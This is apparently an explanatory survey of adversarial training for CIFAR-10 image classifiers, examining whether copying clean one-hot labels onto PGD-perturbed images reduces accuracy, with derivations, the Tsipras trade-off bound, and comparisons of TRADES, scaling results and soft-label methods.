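# One-Hot Labels for Adversarial Examples: Whether They Hold Adversarial Training Back

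## How adversarial training labels its examples

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. If the classifier is a neural network, an attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network assigns it to a different class. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool by generating such altered images and teaching it to classify them correctly. The usual method gives each altered image the label of the original. Several groups of researchers suspect that reusing the label reduces accuracy.

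### What a label does during training

Most of the experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. For each photograph the network computes one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_k$, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

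$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between logits.

Training compares these probabilities with a target, $t$. The usual target is a one-hot label, which puts probability 1 on the class that the dataset's annotators chose and 0 on all the others. The cross-entropy loss measures the disagreement:

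$$\ell = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$$

With a one-hot label for class $y$, the loss reduces to $-\log p_y$. If the photograph above shows a cat, the loss is 0.41. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01.

The training program then works out how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. At the logits this calculation has a very simple answer. Putting the softmax into the cross-entropy, and remembering that the target sums to 1, gives

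$$\ell = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k t_k z_k$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_k$ gives back the softmax probability $p_k$, and the second term gives $t_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains this derivation for beginners, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) repeats it for adversarial training. The result is that training raises a class's logit when the model gives that class less probability than the target does, and lowers it when the model gives it more. The push is stronger when the difference is larger.

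If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a one-hot label for the first class produces a gradient of −0.3 on the first logit and +0.3 on the second, so training widens the gap between them. At 0.9 and 0.1 the gradients shrink to −0.1 and +0.1, so training still widens the gap, but more weakly. The gradients reach zero only when the first probability reaches 1, which no finite logits can produce. A probability of 0.99 needs a gap of 4.6 between the two logits, 0.999 needs 6.9, and each additional nine needs another 2.3.

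If a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3 replaces the one-hot label, the gradient is exactly zero when the network outputs those probabilities, and training leaves the logits unchanged. Above 0.7 the gradient changes sign, so if the first probability rises to 0.9, training lowers it again. The loss is still 0.61 when the output matches the label, but this is harmless because only the gradient changes the parameters. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) makes the same observation about networks that learn from another network's output, and adds that rounding errors leave a tiny residue where the exact gradient would be zero.

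Well before adversarial training became common, researchers worried that one-hot labels keep pushing a network to become more confident. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) argued that this makes the network too confident and may lead it to overfit, fitting its training images at the expense of new ones. The paper proposed label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of the probability evenly across all classes. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

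### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

A clean example is an unperturbed image from the dataset. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example strictly, as a valid image that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified clean example and that the classifier assigns to a different class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the term more loosely, for the output of any procedure that tries to find a near-worst change to the image, whether or not the network then misclassifies it. Adversarial training needs the looser sense, because the attack fails on some images and the network learns from those too.

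The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Although each change is small, the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

The standard way to find those directions is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the same kind of gradient as training does, but computes it with respect to the pixels and leaves the network's parameters fixed. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, moves every colour value one step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

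$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{i}, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the clipping. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained their CIFAR-10 network against attacks of seven steps, each of 2 pixel levels, and tested it against attacks of twenty steps.

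The repetition matters. Kurakin and colleagues had trained a network on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, using single-step attacks. The network did very well against such attacks, but it classified only 3.0% of the images correctly against an iterated attack at a budget of 8 levels.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports a problem it calls label leaking. When single-step adversarial examples were built using the true label, the trained network scored higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The paper attributes this to the single step leaving a simple, predictable mark on the image, which the network learned to recognize and use to infer the label. The effect disappeared when the attack was iterated or did not use the true label.

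### Where the clean label enters

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, which has defined the field since:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Reading from the inside out, $x$ is a clean example, $y$ its label, and $\delta$ a perturbation from the set $S$ that the budget allows. The inner part looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, which is the attack. The outer part looks for the parameters that make this worst loss small on average, which is the training. In practice the program runs PGD on each batch of images, treats the results as ordinary training data, and takes one step of gradient descent. (A theorem by Danskin says that this step does reduce the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the network is smooth. Neither condition quite holds, but Mądry and colleagues saw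 the loss fall steadily anyway.)

Adversarial training perturbs the image $x$ but keeps its label $y$. PGD raises the loss measured against $y$, and the training step then lowers the loss against the same $y$. The adversarial example therefore has the same one-hot label as its clean original, with probability 1 on the original class however far the perturbation has moved the image within its budget.

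Copying the original image's label to the perturbed image made sense because Mądry and colleagues chose the set $S$ of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, so that a person who saw a cat before the perturbation would see a cat after it. On that premise, "cat" is still the correct answer, and a defender wants the network to give that answer under every allowed perturbation. The copied label also lets the objective provide a guarantee. If the loss against $y$ is small for every allowed perturbation, then no allowed perturbation can fool the network.

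Whether an adversarial example should keep the original image's label depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier paper's reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 of the pixel range cannot be right. An attacker who can move each pixel by more than half the range can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, which makes the copied label meaningless. A budget of 8/255 is about one-sixteenth of half the range, and most of the argument over copied labels concerns whether that is small enough for every image or only for most of them.

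### TRADES, where the network supplies the target

A widely used alternative drops the copied label from the adversarial part of the loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the errors a classifier makes under attack into two groups: images it gets wrong even when clean, and images it gets right when clean but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation carries them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, write the loss for one image as

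$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of probabilities for the clean example, $f(x')$ the vector for the adversarial one, and $\beta$ a weight, often 6. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean example with its one-hot label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they agree.

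The target for the adversarial example is the network's own prediction on the clean one. If the network gives the clean photograph 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the perturbed version gets the same 0.7 and 0.3 as its target, and by the $p - t$ rule the gradient on the perturbed logits is zero once the prediction matches that target. The gradient is therefore also zero at the clean image itself, and an attack that started there would never move. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by starting the attack from the clean image plus a little random noise.

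The target is soft, and it also changes during training because the training step differentiates through both predictions. The divergence term therefore pulls the clean prediction towards the adversarial one as well as the other way round. The term's weight controls how much clean accuracy the network loses. On CIFAR-10, with the 18-layer network ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at a weight of 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at a weight of 5.

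PGD training and TRADES behave much alike on true labels, but Dong and colleagues found a sign that they use labels very differently when they trained models adversarially on images with completely random labels. PGD training failed to converge. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set, because its clean term first made the model memorise the clean images and its divergence term then made the model's predictions on the adversarial images match those on the clean ones.

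### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

By the chain rule, the pixel gradient that PGD follows is a sum of the logits' gradients, each weighted by $p_k - t_k$. If a network is extremely confident and correct, every weight is close to zero, computer arithmetic rounds the sum to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The image then looks safe, though it may only be hard to attack this way. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published defence whose robust accuracy was 79.67% under a PGD-style attack on the cross-entropy. Dividing all its logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restored the gradients, and a fuller set of attacks reduced its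 robust accuracy to 40.22%.

That fuller set is AutoAttack, which contains four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13 of them. The drops were fairly small for Mądry and colleagues' network, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and for TRADES, from 56.43% to 53.08%.

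AutoAttack has become the common test of robustness. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on 98 CIFAR-10 models listed there at the 8/255 budget. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. An unusual defence also calls for an adaptive attack, one designed specifically for that defence.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network through PGD training. Its error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its error on attacked training images kept falling. This decline in robust test accuracy as adversarial training continues is called robust overfitting. They addressed it with early stopping, which keeps the network from the point in training where it performed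 best. To find that point without using the test set, they held back 1,000 training images. On a ResNet-18 variant, this gave an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the point with the lowest error on attacked test images.

Early stopping improved adversarial training about as much as several years of new methods had. PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% robust error on the network and attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. A softer label that only slows overfitting will therefore look like a large improvement if the comparison uses the last epoch (the last full pass through the training data), but it may show no improvement over a baseline that stopped before overfitting. Papers now often report results both at the last epoch and with early stopping, as *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) does with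 ResNet-18.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a reasonable baseline for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs using the best epoch of each. PGD training gave 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, so the network misclassified about 17 of every 100 test images without any attack and another 36 under AutoAttack. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 51.81%, five points higher than under AutoAttack.

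The comparison with ordinary training uses the wide 34-layer network from Zhang and colleagues' paper. That network is larger than ResNet-18, so it is fairer to compare its two rows with each other than with ResNet-18.

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | Wang and colleagues |
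| Wide 34-layer, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.29% | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Wide 34-layer, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.49% | – | Zhang and colleagues |

On the wide network, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, but it provides robustness that ordinary training hardly gives. The ordinarily trained ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues used for comparison classified 1.8% of images correctly under the stronger of their two iterated attacks, at a budget of 8 levels. TRADES uses a soft target, yet on ResNet-18 it gains less than one point over PGD training under AutoAttack and loses more than three points of clean accuracy. This is weak evidence about labels, since TRADES also changes the attack and adds a clean term to the loss, but it does show that replacing the copied label is not enough by itself to prevent the drop in clean accuracy.

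### Four claims about the copied label

Critics blame the copied label for this drawback, but they make at least four different claims about what is wrong with it. Papers tend to shift between these claims. Each one calls for a different remedy, so evidence for one has little bearing on the others.

One complaint is that the copied label names the right class but gives it a probability of 1, which is too high for an image that an attacker has pushed towards another class. Dong and colleagues argue that some photographs naturally lie near a decision boundary, so their adversarial examples deserve low confidence, and that a network forced towards certainty on them ends up memorising them. They think this causes robust overfitting. If they are right, it should be enough to keep the same class and lower its probability.

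A stronger complaint is that the copied label is wrong for some perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial case where this certainly happens, using points on a line instead of images. The true class alternates in intervals exactly as wide as the perturbation budget, so every point has a neighbour within the budget that belongs to the other class. A classifier with no clean errors therefore fails on every point under attack. Lowering confidence in the original class would not fully repair the labels, because some of the perturbed points need the other class. Whether real photographs of different classes are ever this close together is an empirical question. Dong and colleagues describe one-hot labels as possibly "noisy", which covers both this complaint and the milder one about confidence, so the two get mixed up.

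The copied label might also reduce accuracy even when it is correct. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the class but that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. A network that must give the same answer before and after the attack learns to ignore those patterns, which makes it less accurate on clean images. A simple model with one dependable feature and many faint ones makes the argument precise. If this explanation is right, the accuracy is lost because the network is robust, and softening the label recovers some of it only if the softer label lets the network keep using the faint patterns.

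Wang and colleagues go furthest, calling the assumption that a clean image and its adversarial example belong in one class "overstrict". They add a dummy class for each real one to hold adversarial examples, and the program converts dummy classes back to real ones in its final answer. For this to work, the network must detect, at least some of the time, that an image has been tampered with. An attacker who knows about the extra classes will probably look for perturbations that land in the wrong one, so the case for this proposal depends more than the case for the others on the quality of the adaptive attacks that researchers run against it.

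## Why a shared label may cost accuracy, and whether real images bear this out

The complaint about faint patterns has the most precise argument behind it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial classification task and proved that a robust classifier for it must give up accuracy. Whether photographs resemble that task is harder to establish, and the evidence is mixed.

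### One reliable feature and many faint ones

The task has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, called features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

With $p = 0.95$, the feature $x_1$ gives the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that is shifted very slightly towards the class.

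Suppose there are 10,000 faint features with a lean of $\eta = 0.04$. Each one has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier that only has to do well on clean inputs will rely on the faint features and mostly ignore $x_1$.

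An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.08$ per feature can subtract $0.08y$ from every faint feature, which moves the lean from $+0.04y$ to $-0.04y$. Each change is tiny compared with the noise, but they all push toward the wrong class, so the average now gives the wrong class more than 99.9% of the time. The attacker gains nothing by changing $x_1$, because a change of 0.08 cannot turn $+1$ negative.

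### What the shared label does to the faint features

Suppose a classifier relies on the faint features when adversarial training with copied labels begins. On clean inputs it is confident and right, so by the $p - t$ rule these inputs barely change its weights. On attacked inputs it is confident and wrong, so the update is close to its maximum. The faint features in those inputs point away from $y$, so training lowers the weights on those features. If the weights went below zero, the attacker would push the features the other way, so only a weight of zero leaves nothing to exploit.

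Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight $w_i$ and takes the sign of the sum. The margin, $y \sum_i w_i x_i$, is positive when the classifier is right. The worst attack lowers it by exactly $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A faint feature with a positive weight adds $w_i \eta$ to the margin of a clean input on average, but under attack it adds $w_i(\eta - \epsilon)$, which equals $-w_i\eta$ when $\epsilon = 2\eta$. It also adds noise, and a negative weight lowers the attacked margin even more. The classifier that minimises the attacked loss therefore gives every faint feature a weight of zero and predicts from $x_1$ alone. Its accuracy is $p$, or 95%, both on clean inputs and under attack. Ordinary training in the same setting yields more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack.

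The proof assumes that training finds the exact solution. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues studied what happens when attacker and classifier take turns, each responding fully to the other's last move. After every turn, the weight on a faint feature flips sign or drops to zero, and if there are enough faint features, the weights never settle. In their simulation, the classifier ended with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The weights reach zero at the equilibrium of the game, where the attacker moves the average of each faint feature to zero, so the feature carries no information about the class. The linear model can't show whether step-by-step training of a real network gets close to that equilibrium.

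### A bound that no choice of labels can change

So far the loss of accuracy might look like a fault of adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues also proved a result about every possible classifier for this task, however anyone trained it. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

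The proof separates *agreeing* inputs, where $x_1$ matches the class, from *misleading* inputs, where it does not. If the classifier gets a share $u$ of the agreeing inputs and a share $v$ of the misleading inputs wrong, its clean error is $pu + (1-p)v$.

After the attack, an agreeing input of class $+1$ still has a reliable feature of $+1$, but its faint features follow the distribution of class $-1$. A clean, misleading input of class $-1$ looks exactly the same, so the classifier cannot tell the two apart. It therefore answers $+1$ on the attacked input only as often as it gets the clean one wrong, which is a share $v$ of the time. By the same reasoning, it is right on attacked misleading inputs as often as it is wrong on clean agreeing ones, a share $u$ of the time. Its robust accuracy under this attack is $pv + (1-p)u$. A defender does best by setting $u$ to zero, so that every clean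 error falls on misleading inputs.

With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, because agreeing inputs are 19 times as common as misleading ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 38% at 98% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ achieves this last limit.

The proof does not depend on how the model is trained, so it covers one-hot labels, soft labels and the probabilities of a teacher model. It also covers an extra class for adversarial examples, because an attack on this task leaves no trace to detect. If we judge by clean data alone, the label copied from the clean input is wrong for most of these attacked inputs. It is right only if we decide in advance that the attack does not change the class.

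The attacker's budget matters a lot, though. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06 instead of 0.08. A linear classifier under adversarial training still gives the faint features no weight and scores 95% on both clean and attacked inputs. But a rule that follows the average of the faint features when it is more than 0.03 from zero, and $x_1$ otherwise, gets about 99.2% of clean inputs and about 80% of attacked ones right. The bound for the larger budget would allow such a rule only 15% on attacked inputs. With the smaller budget, the attacked inputs of one class overlap only partly with the clean inputs of the other, so the training method, including the labels, affects how much accuracy the classifier keeps. The argument about labels matters only if photographs are like this second case.

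### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Tsipras and colleagues call a feature such as $x_1$ robust and the faint ones non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain both kinds. They describe a non-robust feature as a pattern that helps predict the class of new images, but that people do not perceive and an attacker can replace with the pattern of another class.

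In one experiment, they perturbed photographs towards a different class, labelled each one with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all these labels look wrong to a person, yet the network learned to classify ordinary test photographs well. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes they pointed to. Giving a perturbed photograph the same label as the original teaches a network to ignore that information.

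Not everyone accepts that these patterns are features in any strong sense. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) repeated the procedure beyond supervised classification. According to the summary of the debate in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), non-robust features do poorly when a network learns from unlabelled images or has to transfer what it learned to another task. The same summary reports a reply by Nakkiran, who suggested that some adversarial examples are bugs caused by limited data, overfitting or labelling errors. For clean accuracy, however, a pattern only has to help with the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

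Tsipras and colleagues looked for the effect in real training. On handwritten fives and sevens, a linear classifier after adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the budget, as the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Using clean images for half of each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. The steady fall in clean accuracy could occur because a larger budget makes more patterns unusable, or because robust classification is harder to learn from 50,000 images.

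### How far apart the classes are

The bound depends on attacked inputs of one class passing for clean inputs of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether that could happen in real datasets. For each image they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference at any single colour value. An attacker can make two images identical only if this distance is at most twice the budget, which is 16 pixel levels in the usual CIFAR-10 setting.

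The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 of the pixel range apart, or 54 levels. The smallest distance between test and training images was 0.220. Three other datasets had similar margins after Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

They then proved that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations up to $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbed image is at most $r$ from its original, so by the triangle inequality it is at least $r$ from every other class. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

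I think the distances support less than this, or rather, they would come out the same way whether or not the conclusion were true.

The proof requires the distance to every possible image of each class, but a dataset contains only a sample. Two unrelated photographs, each with 3,072 colour values, nearly always differ a lot in at least one value. Inputs from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test easily, even though the bound holds in full for that task. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with the numbers above, even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by more than 4 at some feature, over fifty times the attacker's budget. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets and not the distributions behind them.

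Their training results are more informative. After PGD training on CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images. On attacked images, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 6 from 48.58% to 52.32% under a ten-step PGD attack, and clean accuracy barely changed. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in generalizing from the training images to new ones.

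### Accuracy lost to a shortage of data

Training on a perturbed image can make a network less accurate even when the image's label is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example. A model has to learn how much weight to give two measurements, A and B. The true weights are 1 for A and 0 for B. The training data contain no information about either weight, so the model, which picks the smallest weights that fit, sets both to 0.

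Suppose we add one extra example in which A and B both equal 1 and the correct answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit are then a half each. The error in A's weight falls from 1 to a half, but the error in B's weight rises from 0 to a half. If B varies much more than A among real inputs, the model's predictions get worse overall. With variances of 1 for A and 10 for B, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. More examples would fix this by separating the effects of A and B.

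On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, and that the loss appeared only with more images. An analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, could fit both findings. In that analysis, the gap against a weak attacker first widens with more data and then closes, but it never closes against an attacker strong enough to change the true class.

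Raghunathan and colleagues added data with robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels 500,000 unlabelled photographs and a second network trains adversarially on these and the original images. The table gives their results for a wide 28-layer network, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
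| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

In the PGD rows, every adversarial example still has the label of its clean original, yet the extra images added 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 12.7 points of robust accuracy. The extra images also helped ordinary training a little, so the fair comparison is between rows with the same data. On that comparison, the gap in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Changing the data alone therefore recovered about two-fifths of the lost clean accuracy, and any proposal for better labels should be judged against that improvement.

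### Scale, and images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generative models, and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images of perfect quality it reads

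$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The exponents are small, so halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. The constant 0.48 remains however large $N$ and $D$ become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, against somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for their best network.

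That network classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. To find out why a limit might exist, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. If people had labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the limit from the formula.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Most of these were ambiguous, with no clear object. The other 39% were deceptive, meaning that most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog. The deceptive images are the clearest cases where the label copied from the original image has become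 wrong, which later theorists treat as a form of label noise.

The study is small, and the researchers labelled the images themselves. They misread more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so the perturbation does not account for every failure. The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Perturbations against an ordinary network look like noise to a person, while those against a robust network tend to add parts of another class, as Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed with much larger budgets. A less robust network would probably produce fewer invalid images.

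The evidence on training labels is even thinner. Bartoldson and colleagues show one training-style example, the same horse after a ten-step PGD attack, which looks partly like a horse and partly like a dog. If at most a few per cent of training images are like this, wrong labels can hardly explain most of a loss of eight to twelve points in clean accuracy. They could still matter for the images nearest a class boundary.

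No photograph of a dog in CIFAR-10 lies within 8 levels of the horse, but an image that people call a dog does. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would label that image a horse, which would count as correct on the benchmark.

### The best current results and their labels

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 budget by accuracy under the strongest attack known against each. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. A version modified after training, called MeanSparse, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the modification.

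| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Target for adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 28 layers | 94.78% | 0.0% | None |
| Mądry and colleagues, 34 layers | 87.14% | 44.04% | Copied label |
| Zhang and colleagues, 34 layers | 84.92% | 53.08% | Network's own clean prediction |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 94 layers | 93.68% | 73.71% | Network's own clean prediction |

The leading network does not use copied labels on its adversarial examples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it using TRADES with a weight of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of soft target in 2019, but their network scored nearly 9 points lower on clean images and more than 20 points lower under attack. Most of that difference must come from other changes, above all the 300 million synthetic images and much larger network that Bartoldson and colleagues used. They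 did not train a counterpart with copied one-hot labels, so we don't know how much the soft target contributes at this scale.

Even the most robust networks are less accurate on clean images than undefended ones. *VanillaBench* reports an average clean accuracy of 93.65% for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks, 5.85 points below the best undefended network. Across 96 networks with a known undefended counterpart of the same or a similar design, the average gap is 7.59 points. Many of the robust networks were trained on extra images and their counterparts mostly were not, so the gap would probably be wider with equal data.

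Two entries in the top ten exceed 95% clean accuracy, and both are ensembles. One, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one that can still use non-robust features. It reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under attack, the latter about four points below the leader.

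## Labels that soften with the perturbation

A copied label stays the same however much the attacker changes the image. The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked horses do come to look like dogs, so a better label might depend on how far the image has moved or on what the attack was aiming at. Four proposals from 2018 to 2020 set such a label by formula, with almost no extra computation. All four papers reported higher clean accuracy than adversarial training with copied labels, and two also reported large gains in robust accuracy. These robust gains need the most caution, because soft labels can make a network hard to attack with PGD without making it robust.

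The same example runs through all four methods: a photograph of a cat, ten classes, and an attack that pushes the image towards "dog".

### Bilateral Adversarial Training

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, change the label as well as the image to raise the loss. The cross-entropy $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$ is linear in the target, and its slope with respect to $t_k$ is $v_k = -\log p_k$. The loss therefore rises fastest when target probability moves from the true class $c$ to the classes that the network finds least likely. The new label takes a share $\epsilon_y$ away from the true class and divides it among the others:

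$$t'_k = \epsilon_y\,\frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\sum_{j \neq c}\left(v_j - v_{\min} + \gamma\right)}, \qquad k \neq c$$

Here $v_{\min}$ is the smallest slope among the wrong classes. It belongs to the most confusing class, the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. The constant $\gamma$ is small, for example 0.01. The method makes $\epsilon_y$ as large as possible while keeping the true class's probability at least $\beta$ times that of any other class. Wang and Zhang set $\beta$ to 9 on CIFAR-10.

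Suppose the network gives the photograph a probability of 0.60 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.04 for each of four other classes and 0.01 for each of the last four. The slopes are 1.61 for dog, 3.22 for the classes at 0.04 and 4.61 for the classes at 0.01. The formula then gives $\epsilon_y = 0.406$, and the label is 0.594 for cat, 0.036 for each class at 0.04, 0.066 for each class at 0.01 and only 0.0002 for dog, the class that the attack is pushing the image towards.

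If the network rated all nine wrong classes equally, each would get a probability of 0.056 and cat would keep 0.5. This is a form of label smoothing that spreads probability over the wrong classes only. Wang and Zhang conclude that label smoothing is a kind of adversarial perturbation of the label.

They perturb the image with a fast attack that takes a single step from a random start towards the most confusing class. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results on a wide 28-layer network, where the smoothed label has $\epsilon_y = 0.5$.

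| Attack used in training | Label | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Copied | 89.9% | 43.4% |
| Single step | Smoothed | 91.1% | 53.3% |
| Single step | Computed by the formula | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Seven-step PGD | Copied | 88.0% | 47.6% |
| Seven-step PGD | Computed by the formula | 86.8% | 53.2% |

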